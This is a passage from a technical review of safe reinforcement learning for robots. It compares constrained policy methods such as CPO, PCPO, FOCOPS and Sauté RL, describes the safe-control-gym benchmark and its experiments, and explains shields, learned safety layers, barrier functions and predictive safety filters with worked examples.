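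The estimates are noisy too. If the cost of a single episode has a standard deviation of 50, the average over 30 episodes has a standard error of about 9, more than a third of a limit of 25. A Lagrangian method with a small step size averages this noise over many updates, but CPO acts on each batch separately. The check in step 5 doesn't help much, because it uses the same episodes and surrogate as the proposal. It can catch an error in the straight-line approximation but not one in the surrogate.

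*GUARD* (2023), a separate benchmark, found the same pattern as Safety Gym. Lagrangian methods were generally the safest, while CPO and its relatives sacrificed safety to keep their return close to that of unconstrained training, particularly in tasks with many sensors and joints. However, Lagrangian methods struggled to earn any reward with robot arms.

### Projection and first-order methods

PCPO (projection-based constrained policy optimization) splits CPO's problem in two. It first takes the best step for the return, ignoring the cost. If the new policy's estimated cost is over the limit, it then moves to the nearest policy that satisfies the limit. In the two-parameter example, the first step goes to (0.6, 0.8) and the second to (0.6, 0.3). The predicted cost is 25, as with CPO, but the return rises by only 3.0 instead of 4.1, because PCPO shortens its move in the second parameter without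 moving further in the first. *CSPO* (2026) describes this as a simpler update that enforces the constraint only after the reward step.

PCPO has an advantage when the policy is already over its limit. In the example, no step of length one can bring the cost down from 40 to 25. CPO ignores the return and takes the step (0, −1), which reduces the cost to 30. PCPO needs no separate recovery rule and takes the step (0.6, −1.5), with a predicted cost of 25. But this step is about 1.6 units long, so it is outside the region where the predictions are reliable. For this reason, the worst-case bound that *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) proves for the method loosens as the starting violation grows. Here, with other quantities equal, it permits an excess 1.8 times as large as for a policy that starts within its limit.

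Yang and colleagues reported that PCPO had less than a third of the constraint violations of earlier methods and about 15 per cent more reward, averaged over four tasks. Two were robot tasks from the original CPO paper and two were traffic management tasks with fairness constraints. None came from Safety Gym, so the result does not show that PCPO overcomes the errors that made CPO fail there. PCPO's projection relies on the same cost surrogate as CPO.

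FOCOPS, the method of *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020), avoids the matrix H. It starts by asking what the best update would be if the policy could assign any probability to any action, without the restrictions of a neural network. This problem has a nearly explicit solution:

**new probability ∝ old probability × exp((A_R − ν A_C) / μ).**

The advantages A_R and A_C measure how much more return and cost an action leads to than the policy's average action in that state. Suppose a robot chooses equally often between a detour (A_R = 1, A_C = 0) and a shortcut (A_R = 1.5, A_C = 2). With ν = 0.5 and μ = 1, the factors are e¹ for the detour and e^0.5 for the shortcut, so the robot should now choose the detour 62 per cent of the time. FOCOPS then trains the network to imitate these probabilities in the visited states, which needs only ordinary gradients. Unlike CPO,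 it adjusts ν gradually from one update to the next, so it keeps the running correction of a Lagrangian method. In its developers' tests, it performed better than CPO while approximately satisfying the constraints.

CUP, from *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022), returns to PCPO's approach of improving the policy and then projecting it. PCPO solves a simplified, convex version of each step, while CUP works on the original problem with ordinary gradient steps. Safety-Gymnasium's developers later compared all of these methods on the same tasks.

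### Sauté RL and the remaining budget

The methods described so far all limit the average cost, whereas Sauté RL (short for "safety augmented") aims to keep nearly every episode within the limit. It changes only the environment, so it works with PPO, TRPO and many other learning algorithms. It adds the remaining share of the cost budget to the robot's observations. With a budget of 25, this share starts at 1 and falls by 0.04 with each unsafe step. After the 26th unsafe step it is negative, and from then on the robot receives a fixed poor score at every step, whatever it does.

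Sootla and colleagues tested whether this extra number mattered by removing it from a double pendulum task. The policy then stayed well below its budget and earned less reward, apparently because it had to be careful all the time. A policy trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 could follow a new budget without retraining. Other researchers later applied the budget idea to language models.

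In theory, an infinite penalty for exceeding the budget produces the best policy that stays within it with probability one, if such a policy exists. In practice, the penalty must be finite. On the double pendulum, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes that exceeded the budget, but penalties of 10,000 and 100,000 increased it again, probably because such large numbers disrupt training.

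The tests covered two pendulum tasks, a robot arm (Reacher) and a simplified Safety Gym task in which a Point or Car robot had to reach a goal next to a fixed hazard. Sootla and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds and then ran 100 episodes per seed. They looked at the whole distribution of costs and not only at the average. For the comparison with PID control, they used data from training instead. These are the results for the Point robot, with a budget of 20:

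| Method | Return | Mean cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2.89 | 16.18 | 52.00 | 55.08 |
| CPO | 2.93 | 17.92 | 52.00 | 58.04 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 2.96 | 19.21 | 52.00 | 55.05 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 2.90 | 18.24 | 52.00 | 59.78 |
| CVaR-Lagrangian | 2.90 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 33.02 |
| Sauté TRPO | 2.77 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

CVaR-Lagrangian limits the average cost of the worst one per cent of episodes. The four methods above it in the table had average costs under 20, but at least one episode in ten had a cost of 52 or more. Sauté TRPO almost never incurred a cost, and its return was only about 6 per cent lower than TRPO-Lagrangian's. Its mean cost of 0.19 implies that the rare episodes with any cost had about 19 or more each, and a few exceeded the budget in tests after training.

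The table shows clearly how much an average can obscure, but it is a weak test of the Lagrangian methods. Sootla and colleagues set the budget at roughly the average cost of unconstrained TRPO, so TRPO already satisfied the average constraint and the multiplier had almost nothing to correct. They also tuned Sauté for this task but ran CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian with default settings.

The double pendulum gives stronger evidence because the Lagrangian method was tuned there as well. It met its limit on average by favouring reward from some starting positions and safety from others, while Sauté stayed within the budget from every starting position. On Reacher, with a budget of 10, the 99th percentile of cost was 9.12 for Sauté, 10.94 for PID-Lagrangian and 14.85 for TRPO-Lagrangian.

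Sauté doesn't make training itself safe, as Sootla and colleagues acknowledge. The robot learns to stay within its budget by exceeding it and receiving the penalty.

### What the theory guarantees

Stooke and colleagues cite two convergence proofs for the basic Lagrangian method, one by Tessler and colleagues and the other in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, a 2019 paper by Paternain and colleagues. A zero duality gap means that, with the right multiplier, the highest possible value of the adjusted objective L equals the best return within the cost limit. For the cleaning robot that could work fast (return 100, cost 60) or carefully (return 70, cost 20), a multiplier of 0.75 makes L 73.75 for both behaviours. This equals the return of the best mixture within the limit, one fast episode in eight. But always working fast also maximises L, despite its cost of 60, so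 even the right multiplier does not ensure a safe policy.

The proof by Tessler and colleagues assumes that the multiplier changes slowly, that both step sizes shrink towards zero, and that every policy whose cost no small change can reduce is already within the limit. Deep reinforcement learning rarely meets these conditions. Programs usually keep the multiplier's step size constant and change the multiplier after every batch, before the policy has fully adapted. A neural network can also get stuck in unsafe behaviour that no small change improves.

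PID control deliberately departs from the theory because it relies on moving the multiplier quickly. Stooke and colleagues left a rigorous analysis to future work. PCPO has a convergence theorem, but the theorem assumes that the set of safe parameters is convex (any blend of two safe settings is also safe), which is not guaranteed for a neural network.

Research from 2026 has not closed this gap. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls oscillation a serious issue. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a neural network to set a separate multiplier for each state. It also adds a penalty on the squared constraint violation, which damps oscillation much as the proportional term in PID control does. The paper proves that the multipliers converge under standard assumptions, but convergence alone does not make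 training safe.

*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) adds the same kind of penalty to policies that generate actions by gradually removing random noise. These policies met the cost limit on every task tested, which the paper describes as empirical convergence to a solution of the constrained problem. Meeting the limit shows that the policies are safe enough on those tasks, but it doesn't show whether they earn the highest return possible within the limit.

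## safe-control-gym: a benchmark from control engineering, 2021 to 2022

CPO and the Lagrangian methods have to learn by trial and error which actions are unsafe. Control engineers usually work out safe commands in advance, using equations that describe how the robot moves. In 2021, Angela Schoellig's laboratory at the University of Toronto released safe-control-gym, a benchmark that lets researchers test both kinds of method on the same tasks.

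### Why Gym did not suit control researchers

The group had first reviewed the literature of both fields in *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) and found that researchers evaluated their methods in very different ways. Those who started from a model of the robot and improved it with data mostly used abstract numerical examples, while those who worked on safe reinforcement learning mostly used simulated robots and grid worlds. Only a minority published their code, and many of the simulated environments were unlike real robots, for instance because nothing in them varied.

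Few control researchers used OpenAI Gym, although it was the obvious shared platform. In *safe-control-gym*, Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) attributed this partly to Gym having no equations of motion and no way to state a constraint. PPO needs only observations and rewards, but a controller that plans ahead must also predict the effect of each command. Without these equations, its user would have to write a separate model of the simulated robot, and two groups could easily write different ones. Safety Gym had added a cost to Gym, but this cost recorded a violation only after it had happened. Google's realworldrl_suite, another set of simulated robot tasks, included noise and changes in physical properties but also supplied no equations.

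### Models, constraints and disturbances

safe-control-gym keeps the Gym interface, so a reinforcement learning program written for Gym can run in it. It adds a symbolic model of each robot, which stores the equations of motion as formulas that a program can manipulate. The suite uses CasADi, an open-source library that can differentiate such formulas. A controller can therefore calculate how a little more thrust would change a drone's path, without having to estimate it from trials. At every reset, the environment hands over the equations, the function that scores performance, the constraints, the starting state and the target.

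Users declare constraints as functions of the state x and the input u, which is the control engineer's word for an action. Each constraint has the form:

**c(xᵢ, uᵢ) ≤ 0 at every step i.**

A constraint can apply to the robot's state, such as its position, or to its input, such as the thrust of a motor. The environment evaluates every constraint at each step and returns the result.

The symbolic model omits the disturbances because an engineer's model of a real robot is never complete. Users can randomise the starting state and physical parameters such as mass or length. They can add noise, a sudden step or a brief impulse to the commands sent to the robot or to the measurements it returns. They can also apply extra forces to the robot, and a second learning program can choose these forces to make the task as hard as possible. A configuration file records all the settings, so another group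 can repeat an experiment under the same conditions.

### The systems and the tasks

The first version had three simulated systems. In cart-pole, a standard test problem since the mid-1980s, a cart on a straight track has to balance a hinged pole. The other two are simplified versions of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors.

| System | State | Input |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Position and velocity of the cart, angle and angular velocity of the pole | Horizontal force on the cart |
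| 1D quadrotor | Height and vertical velocity | Total thrust |
| 2D quadrotor | Horizontal and vertical position, both velocities, tilt and rate of tilt | Thrust of each of two pairs of rotors |

All three are unstable, so the controller has to keep correcting them. The 1D quadrotor has linear equations and is simple enough for teaching. Cart-pole is harder than it looks, because the cart has to move briefly left before it can travel right without dropping the pole.

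Each system has two tasks. In stabilisation, the controller holds the system at a fixed point, for example with the drone hovering. In trajectory tracking, it follows a moving target around a circle, a square or a figure of eight, or along a sine wave. The usual score for both is a quadratic error:

**J = ½ Σ [(x − x_ref)ᵀ Q (x − x_ref) + (u − u_ref)ᵀ R (u − u_ref)].**

Here x_ref and u_ref are the target state and the input that would hold the system there. The matrices Q and R weight deviations in state and input. Control engineers call J a cost, but it measures poor control and is separate from the safety cost of a CMDP. Reinforcement learning algorithms can use the negative of J as the reward. Cart-pole stabilisation also has the traditional reward, a constant for every step the pole stays up.

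### One quadrotor task step by step

Suppose the 2D quadrotor has to hover at a height of 1 metre and must never sink below 0.9 metres. Write x and z for its horizontal position and height, θ for its tilt, and T₁ and T₂ for the thrusts of the two pairs of rotors. The equations of motion are:

**ẍ = sin θ (T₁ + T₂) / m**

**z̈ = cos θ (T₁ + T₂) / m − g**

**θ̈ = (T₂ − T₁) d / I**

The constants are the drone's mass m, gravity g, the effective distance d from the rotors to the centre, and the moment of inertia I. The height constraint is 0.9 − z ≤ 0.

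A controller can use these equations to predict the effect of a tilt before the drone moves. If the drone holds a tilt of 10 degrees and its thrust equals its weight, it drifts sideways and accelerates downwards at about 0.15 metres per second squared. It would reach the 0.9 metre floor after about 1.2 seconds, or 58 steps at 50 commands per second. Raising the thrust by 1.5 per cent prevents the descent. A Safety Gym agent in the same position would receive a cost of 0 until it crossed the floor, and then a cost of 1.

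| | Safety Gym agent | safe-control-gym controller |
|---|---|---|
| At reset | Sensor readings | State, equations, constraints as formulas, target |
| At each step | Sensor readings, reward, cost | State, reward, value of each constraint |

The constraint value also shows how far the drone is from the limit. At a height of 0.94 metres the value is −0.04, so the drone has 4 centimetres to spare.

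If a disturbance acts on the drone and it is 10 per cent heavier than the model assumes, the thrust that should hold it level lets it sink to the floor in about half a second. The controller has to detect the error from its measurements, which may also be noisy. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres and the drone is at a height of 0.95 metres, about one reading in six would place it below the floor. Much of the research the suite supports is about combining an imperfect model with data in this way.

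### The controllers

The suite includes ready-made controllers from both fields.

| Family | Methods | How they work |
|---|---|---|
| Linear-quadratic control | LQR, iterative LQR | Correct each deviation from the target in proportion to its size, with gains calculated from a linear approximation of the model |
| Model predictive control (MPC) | Linear MPC, nonlinear MPC | Plan a short sequence of inputs within the constraints, carry out the first and plan again |
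| Learning-based control | GP-MPC | Use data to correct the model behind MPC, and tighten the constraints where the correction is uncertain |
| Reinforcement learning | PPO, soft actor-critic (SAC) | Train a neural network by trial and error, without the equations |
| Robust reinforcement learning | RARL, RAP | Train a policy against one or more learned opponents that disturb the robot |
| Safety filters | Safety layer, predictive safety certification, control barrier functions | Modify an action that would lead to a violation |

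The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) is quick to compute but does not account for constraints, whereas MPC includes them in every plan. The GP in GP-MPC is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and a measure of confidence in it.

The suite has no Lagrangian method and no CPO, and both were still missing from the controllers listed in its instructions in 2025, as recorded by Ecosyste.ms. PPO is the only algorithm in both the 2019 Safety Gym experiments and the safe-control-gym paper, so readers can't tell from the two sets of results whether a constrained reinforcement learning method is safer than MPC.

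### Control performance and data efficiency

Yuan and colleagues compared LQR, GP-MPC, PPO and SAC on cart-pole stabilisation and on a 2D quadrotor that had to follow a sine wave. They ran LQR twice, once with the correct physical parameters and once with parameters 50 per cent too high. GP-MPC started from the same wrong parameters.

All of the controllers stabilised the cart-pole and followed the quadrotor's path. GP-MPC moved the cart-pole almost exactly as LQR did with the correct parameters, so it had learned to compensate for its inaccurate model. PPO and SAC produced quite different motion and made the quadrotor's tilt and horizontal speed oscillate slowly. On cart-pole, some of the difference probably comes from the reward. PPO and SAC received the same reward for every step with the pole upright, while the other controllers minimised the quadratic error. Yuan and colleagues acknowledged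 that such choices make a fair comparison harder.

GP-MPC needed much less data than the reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and SAC. Before any learning, it already performed at a level they reached only after 400 seconds of simulated experience in one comparison and 1,000 seconds in the other, or about 4,000 and 10,000 steps at roughly ten steps per second. It then reached its own best performance with about a tenth of the data they needed. PPO's and SAC's scores varied widely during training, but both ended up performing about as well as GP-MPC.

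Yuan and colleagues described learning-based control as "orders of magnitude more data-efficient" than model-free reinforcement learning, although a tenth of the data is only one order of magnitude less. They attributed the advantage largely to the model, so the experiment measures how much a reasonable model helps and gives little evidence about which algorithm learns better from the same information. The model was also fairly easy to correct, because it had the right equations with the wrong parameter values.

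In an earlier experiment on the suite, Brunke and colleagues gave two controllers a model in which a quadrotor's mass and moment of inertia were one and a half times their true values, and set a diagonal boundary that the quadrotor must not cross. Linear MPC soon crossed it, because the real drone was lighter than the model assumed. If full thrust is twice the drone's true weight, for example, the drone accelerates upwards at about 9.8 metres per second squared, while the model predicts only 3.3, so the drone climbs three times as fast as planned. GP-MPC corrected the model with 800 samples, or 80 seconds of flight, and stayed inside the boundary, keeping a margin that depended on the uncertainty of its predictions.

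In the same review, PPO used more than nine hours of simulated time to learn cart-pole stabilisation with limits on the cart's position. The task is different, so this is not directly comparable with the 80 seconds, but the difference in training time matters on hardware. The suite simulates a cart-pole about 22 times faster than real time with constraints and disturbances switched on, so nine hours of experience takes about 25 minutes on a laptop. A physical cart-pole would need the full nine hours, and somebody would have to reset it after every failure.

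### Constraint violations and robustness

Brunke and colleagues also trained a version of PPO with a fixed penalty for coming close to a violation. Over ten random seeds, it learned to control the cart-pole as well as a version with a safety filter. It had substantially fewer violations than plain PPO, but more than the filtered version. A fixed penalty had failed badly on the HalfCheetah robot in the tests by Tessler and colleagues. Cart-pole is a much easier case because keeping the cart near the centre hardly conflicts with balancing the pole.

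Yuan and colleagues set an "impossible" tracking task, in which the quadrotor's target path ran outside its permitted area, so a controller could satisfy the constraint only by giving up part of the path. Linear MPC with parameters that were too high broke the constraint. GP-MPC stayed within the permitted area and followed the path as far as it could. PPO with a safety filter neither followed the path nor fully satisfied the constraint. The test is useful because a score based on tracking alone would favour controllers that leave the permitted area.

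To test robustness, the safe-control-gym paper trains three policies to balance a pole on a cart, then varies the pole's length and the noise on the cart's commands. One policy was trained with plain PPO, one with PPO and a new random pole length in each episode (domain randomisation), and one with RAP, which uses learned opponents that interfere with the commands. Domain randomisation did better than plain PPO in both tests, although it had not trained with noise. RAP coped with noise but not with changes in length. A policy that withstands one kind of disturbance may therefore fail under another, so a benchmark has to vary them separately.

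Yuan and colleagues did not tune each controller carefully, and said they wanted to compare both fields on the same axes, not to rank the methods. They published mostly curves, without normalised scores or a ranking rule like Safety Gym's. The large differences, such as in how much data the methods used, are probably real, but small differences between two well-trained controllers could disappear with better tuning.

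### A limit at every step and a limit on average

Constraints in safe-control-gym are hard, whereas the usual Safety Gym limit allows an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode. For a quadrotor that receives 50 commands per second, 25 unsafe steps could mean half a second below its minimum height, which is long enough for a collision.

Brunke and colleagues distinguish three levels of safety. The highest requires hard constraints. The middle level requires each constraint to hold at each step with at least a chosen probability. The lowest only encourages safety, through a penalty or a limit on total expected violations. They place the CMDP at the lowest level, so by their classification even a Lagrangian method that meets its cost limit exactly provides the weakest kind of safety.

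A numerical example shows the difference between the lower two levels. If a drone is safe with a probability of at least 97.5 per cent at each of 1,000 steps, it has at most 25 unsafe steps on average, which meets the usual Safety Gym limit. A drone that drops below its minimum altitude for the same 25 steps in every episode also meets that limit, but it fails the per-step requirement because its probability of being safe at those steps is zero.

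A controller can still violate a declared hard constraint. PPO, for example, can run in safe-control-gym and violate the constraints freely. When Yuan and colleagues compared controllers on cart-pole, they plotted the fraction of time each spent in violation. This measure is very close to Safety Gym's cost rate, even though safe-control-gym's requirements are stricter.

Guarantees at the higher levels also depend on assumptions. Robust forms of MPC, for example, can guarantee that a constraint holds only if the disturbances stay within known bounds. Normally distributed noise has no bound, so a controller can offer at most a high probability of safety against it. Such assumptions are difficult to check before a robot starts work, and Brunke and colleagues list this as an open problem. A CMDP needs fewer assumptions because its guarantee is weaker.

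### What the suite gives up

The systems have to be simple for the benchmark to supply exact equations. The 2D quadrotor has six state variables and two inputs, whereas Safety Gym's Doggo has twelve controls, and even Safety Gym's Point robot receives 48 lidar readings in PointGoal1. In the original safe-control-gym tasks, the controller gets the state directly, sometimes with noise, so it never has to find an obstacle with sensors or work out where it is.

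Yuan and colleagues chose simple systems so that readers could easily understand the comparisons. But simple systems favour methods that rely on a model. The equations for a drone in free flight fit on three lines, while a walking robot's equations change abruptly every time a foot touches the ground. Brunke and colleagues write that most safe control methods cannot yet handle this kind of contact, and that many have worked only on small toy problems. The Lagrangian methods failed at safe walking in 2019, and safe-control-gym has no task to test whether a controller with a model does any better.

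*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) suggests that safe-control-gym may suit research on sim-to-real transfer better than Safety Gym, because its disturbances can imitate many of the imperfections of real robots. The review bases this judgement on the suite's features, not on a transfer experiment. *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robotics*, a University of Toronto thesis, uses the suite to test model-free methods for transfer, robustness and constraint satisfaction.

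### The suite by 2026

The suite has grown modestly. Its instructions now cover a quadrotor that flies in three dimensions and an optional faster solver for MPC, and the software runs on Gymnasium, the successor to Gym. According to Ecosyste.ms' *safe-control-gym* page, about 750 users had bookmarked the code and 144 had copied it. The latest listed version is 1.0.0, and separate releases preserve the code behind the two 2021 papers.

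Schoellig now heads the Learning Systems and Robotics Lab at the Technical University of Munich. In September 2026, the lab still presented the suite as its simulation benchmark on its *safe robot learning* page, which also listed a 2022 robot learning competition.

Researchers still cite the suite in work that starts from known equations. *GCImOpt* (2026), for example, trains policies to imitate optimal trajectories. In its planar quadrotor experiment, a laptop calculated 20,000 of these trajectories in about five and a half minutes. The policy learns from them, so it does not need to learn by trial and error, which could crash a drone.

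## Shields and safety filters: how they work and how they were tested

Shields, or safety filters, check each action the policy chooses, whereas Lagrangian methods change the policy itself. The main kinds of filter differ in what the designer must supply beforehand, and their guarantees depend on that input.

| Filter | What the designer supplies | What it checks | What it changes | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
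| Logic-based shield | Safety rules and a rough model with finitely many states | Whether a violation could become unavoidable after the action | Removes the action from the policy's options or replaces it | No violations if the model covers everything the environment can do |
| Learned safety layer | Measurable quantities, their limits and past data | The predicted value of each quantity one step ahead | Moves the action just far enough to meet the limit | None |
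| Control barrier function | Equations of motion and a function that is negative in unsafe states | How fast this function would fall | Picks the nearest action that meets the condition | The robot stays in the safe set if the equations and error bounds are right |
| Predictive filter | Equations of motion, constraints and a set of states where the robot can stay safely | Whether a safe plan exists after the action | Picks the nearest action with such a plan, or follows the last plan | The constraints hold if model errors stay within known bounds |

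### Shields built from logical rules

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues build a shield from written rules. In one example, an agent opens and closes the inflow valve of a 100-litre hot water tank and tries to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The designer writes these rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "at the next step" to ordinary logic.

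The designer also supplies a rough model of the tank, in which between 0 and 1 litres flow out per second and an open valve lets in between 1 and 2. The model can leave out how energy use depends on the water level, because the rules don't depend on this relationship. The agent learns it by trial and error.

A program then builds the shield before training starts:

1. It combines the rules and the model into a game. At each turn, the environment picks a water level that the model permits, and the agent picks a valve setting. The game for the tank has 602 states.
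2. It discards every state that breaks a rule, then every state in which each available action might lead to a discarded state. It repeats this until no more states drop out.
3. In each remaining state, it permits only the actions that are certain to lead to another remaining state.

The resulting shield does not let the valve open when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Opening it commits the agent to three seconds of inflow, which could add 6 litres if no water leaves.

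The shield can act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions, or afterwards, by replacing an unsafe choice with a safe one. The agent can also submit a ranked list, from which the shield takes the first safe action. When the shield replaces an action, the learning algorithm can either penalize the original choice or assign it the reward the replacement earned. Either way, the shield has to stay on after training, because the learned policy may still propose unsafe actions.

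Alshiekh and colleagues proved that the shield enforces the rules and that it blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model could otherwise cause a violation. Both results depend on the model being accurate. If the inlet could deliver 3 litres per second, more than the model allows, the tank might overflow despite the shield.

"Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding" reports tests of shields on grid worlds, a simulated car, a water tank and the Atari game Seaquest. With a shield, the car never crashed and learned faster, while without one it was still crashing into walls at the end of training. In the water tank, the agent found the best policy with or without a shield, but got there much sooner with one.

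In Seaquest, the agent steered a submarine using only screen images. The shield enforced two rules about when to surface, and the agent's score stayed about the same. The shield read the submarine's depth, oxygen supply and number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. It therefore needed no model of the rest of the game, but a physical robot would have to measure such quantities reliably.

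Computing the shields for the grid worlds, the car and the tank took two seconds or less. But Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, consider the method suitable only for small sets of discrete states, because the computation needed to build a shield grows exponentially with the number of states.

### A safety layer learned from data

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, replaced the designer's model with one learned from data. The designer chooses quantities that the robot can measure, such as a temperature or a distance, and sets a limit C for each. A neural network learns from past data how strongly an action changes each quantity in a given state. If the quantity is now c, the prediction for the next step is:

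**next value ≈ c + g(s)·a.**

Here a is the action, s is the state and g(s) is the network's output. If the prediction is over the limit, the layer corrects the action:

**new a = a − λ g(s), where λ = max(0, (c + g(s)·a − C) / (g(s)·g(s))).**

This is the smallest change that brings the prediction back to the limit. λ is a Lagrange multiplier, but the layer recalculates it for each action.

Suppose a ball is at position 0.85 on a line and must not go beyond 0.9. The action is its velocity, and g is 0.2. If the policy proposes a velocity of 0.5, the predicted position is 0.95. The layer calculates λ = 0.05 / 0.04 = 1.25 and reduces the velocity to 0.25, which puts the predicted position at 0.9.

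The formula assumes that only one limit matters at a time. This is reasonable for a ball near one wall, but less so for a robot close to several obstacles. A standard solver can handle several limits at once, although it takes longer.

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks with ten random seeds each. In two tasks, a ball followed a target inside an interval or a cube. In the other two, a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the walls. The learning algorithm was DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which handles continuous actions. They ran an evaluation episode after every training episode, and no evaluation episode ended in a violation in the 40 runs with the layer.

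They also tried a fixed penalty near the walls, with six widths for the penalised zone. At every width, many episodes still ended in a violation. In the spaceship tasks, DDPG learned to reach the target only with the safety layer. Without it, the ship kept hitting a wall and starting again before it had found the target.

The count of zero violations excludes those that occurred during data collection. For each task, the network first learned from 1,000 episodes of random actions, each ending at a time limit or a violation. Safety Gym's cost rate would include these violations if the robot had to gather the data itself. A data centre or factory may already have suitable records, the situation Dalal and colleagues had in mind.

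The quality of these records is hard to judge from the network's accuracy. When each episode in the data repeated a single random action, the network predicted more accurately but the safety layer worked worse. Dalal and colleagues concluded that the variety of the data mattered more than the network's accuracy.

The layer predicts only one step ahead, so it can act too late. A cart moving towards a wall at 3 metres per second needs 2.25 metres to stop if its brakes can slow it by at most 2 metres per second each second. If the cart is 1 metre from the wall, a layer that predicts a tenth of a second ahead calculates that about 0.7 metres will remain, so it accepts any action. Dalal and colleagues reduced this risk by starting the corrections slightly before the real boundary. For the spaceship, they used a gap of 0.05 in a corridor of width 1. The gap needed depends on how quickly the robot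 can change course.

### A barrier function for a cart

A control barrier function looks further ahead by building the stopping distance into the definition of safety. It assigns each state a number h, which is zero or more in the safe set and negative outside it. The filter limits how fast h may fall:

**dh/dt ≥ −α h,**

where α is a positive constant. The value can fall quickly while the robot is far from danger, but it must stop falling by the time it reaches zero. A robot that starts in the safe set therefore stays there.

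Suppose the cart is at distance d from the wall and moves towards it at speed v. The action is its acceleration a towards the wall, between −2 and 2 metres per second squared. Distance alone is a poor choice for h, because the acceleration affects the speed first and the distance only later. A better choice is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop:

**h = d − v²/4.**

This value changes at a rate of −v − va/2, so while the cart moves towards the wall the barrier condition becomes:

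**a ≤ 2αh/v − 2.**

Suppose α is 1 and the cart is 2.5 metres from the wall, moving towards it at 2 metres per second. Then h is 1.5. The policy outputs an acceleration of 1, which would make h fall by 3 per second, twice the permitted rate. The condition allows accelerations up to −0.5, so the filter chooses −0.5, the permitted value closest to the policy's output, and the cart brakes gently.

The value of α determines how early the filter intervenes. With α = 2, the filter would have just barely allowed the proposed acceleration. When h reaches zero, the condition requires full braking for any value of α, and the cart can always brake fully. A valid barrier function must leave the filter at least one acceptable action in every safe state.

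With several controls, the filter finds the nearest acceptable action by solving a small optimisation problem. This is quick if the action enters the equations of motion linearly. Finding h is harder, and Krasowski and colleagues note that moving obstacles add to the difficulty.

The guarantee also depends on how accurately the equations describe the cart. Suppose the brakes have worn and can slow the cart by only 1 metre per second each second. At 1.5 metres from the wall and a speed of 2 metres per second, the filter calculates h = 0.5 and treats the state as safe. But the cart needs 2 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at 1 metre per second even under full braking. If the designer knows how weak the brakes can become, h can use the longer stopping distance, v²/2. The filter then protects the cart whether or not the brakes are worn, but slows it down earlier.

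### Predictive filters and their backup plans

A predictive filter doesn't need a function like h. It uses the equations of motion to search for a safe plan, much as model predictive control does:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The filter finds the nearest action that it can follow with a complete plan. The plan has to satisfy every constraint and end in a safe terminal set, where a known controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely.
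3. The robot carries out the first action, and the filter stores the rest of the plan.
4. If the filter finds no new plan at the next step, the robot follows the stored one until the filter finds a new plan or the robot reaches the terminal set.

For the cart, the terminal set consists of the states where it is stopped in front of the wall. Suppose the filter acts every half second, and the cart is again 2.5 metres from the wall, moving at 2 metres per second. Accelerating at 1 metre per second squared until the next step would leave it 1.375 metres from the wall, moving at 2.5 metres per second. It would then need 1.56 metres to stop, so the filter rejects the action. The highest acceleration that leaves enough room is about 0.74 metres per second squared.

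The barrier condition with α = 1 made the cart brake in the same situation. The predictive filter lets the cart speed up because it requires only that the cart can still stop. This gives the policy more freedom, but the cart has to brake almost fully from the next step onwards.

If the robot starts with a valid plan and the model is exact, the stored plan is always available. Disturbances with known bounds require a more cautious version that leaves room for the worst case. The search also takes computing time at every step, so for fast robots this version often has to use linear equations. Moving obstacles make the problem harder because a place where the robot can safely stop now may not be safe later. Krasowski and colleagues knew of no straightforward way to keep the guarantee when obstacles move.

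### The filter experiments in safe-control-gym

The safety layer in safe-control-gym learns from data, while the barrier function and the predictive filter use the suite's equations and constraints. This let researchers compare filters that rely on different amounts of prior knowledge.

Yuan and colleagues tracked how violations on cart-pole changed with more training data for plain PPO, PPO with a safety layer, GP-MPC, and a barrier filter that uses data to correct its model. The barrier filter and GP-MPC started from the same inaccurate model.

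To minimise violations, GP-MPC and the barrier filter needed far fewer training examples than PPO with the safety layer. After training, the three methods satisfied the constraints about equally well. Plain PPO also improved, but never matched GP-MPC or the barrier filter. Using even an inaccurate model therefore avoided a lot of unsafe experience on this task. The final results are less informative about the filters, because GP-MPC did as well without one.

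The safety layer was also the filter that failed to keep PPO fully within the constraint in the "impossible" quadrotor task. In the 2018 experiments by Dalal and colleagues, the same type of layer had no violations. The comparison is loose because the learning algorithms differed, but the quadrotor task is plausibly harder for a filter that looks one step ahead. A quadrotor can't stop at once, and the target path repeatedly led it towards the boundary. The earlier result may be due as much to the tasks as to the method.

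### Masking, replacement and projection compared

Krasowski and colleagues compared three ways to handle actions that a filter identifies as unsafe. Masking restricts the policy to safe actions before it selects one. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a random safe action or one from a failsafe controller. Projection moves an unsafe action to the nearest safe one, as in the cart example.

All three filters were tested on an inverted pendulum and a 2D quadrotor that had to hover at a fixed point, with five learning algorithms and ten random seeds per setting. The filters used the same precomputed set of safe states, so they differed only in how they changed the action. The disturbances on the quadrotor had known bounds, as the guarantee requires.

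No filtered policy had any violations during training or in the test episodes. The table gives the average reward over 30 quadrotor test episodes for three of the learning algorithms. Values closer to zero are better. TD3 is a later version of DDPG, and the discrete form of PPO chooses from a fixed list of actions.

| Filter | PPO, continuous | PPO, discrete | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
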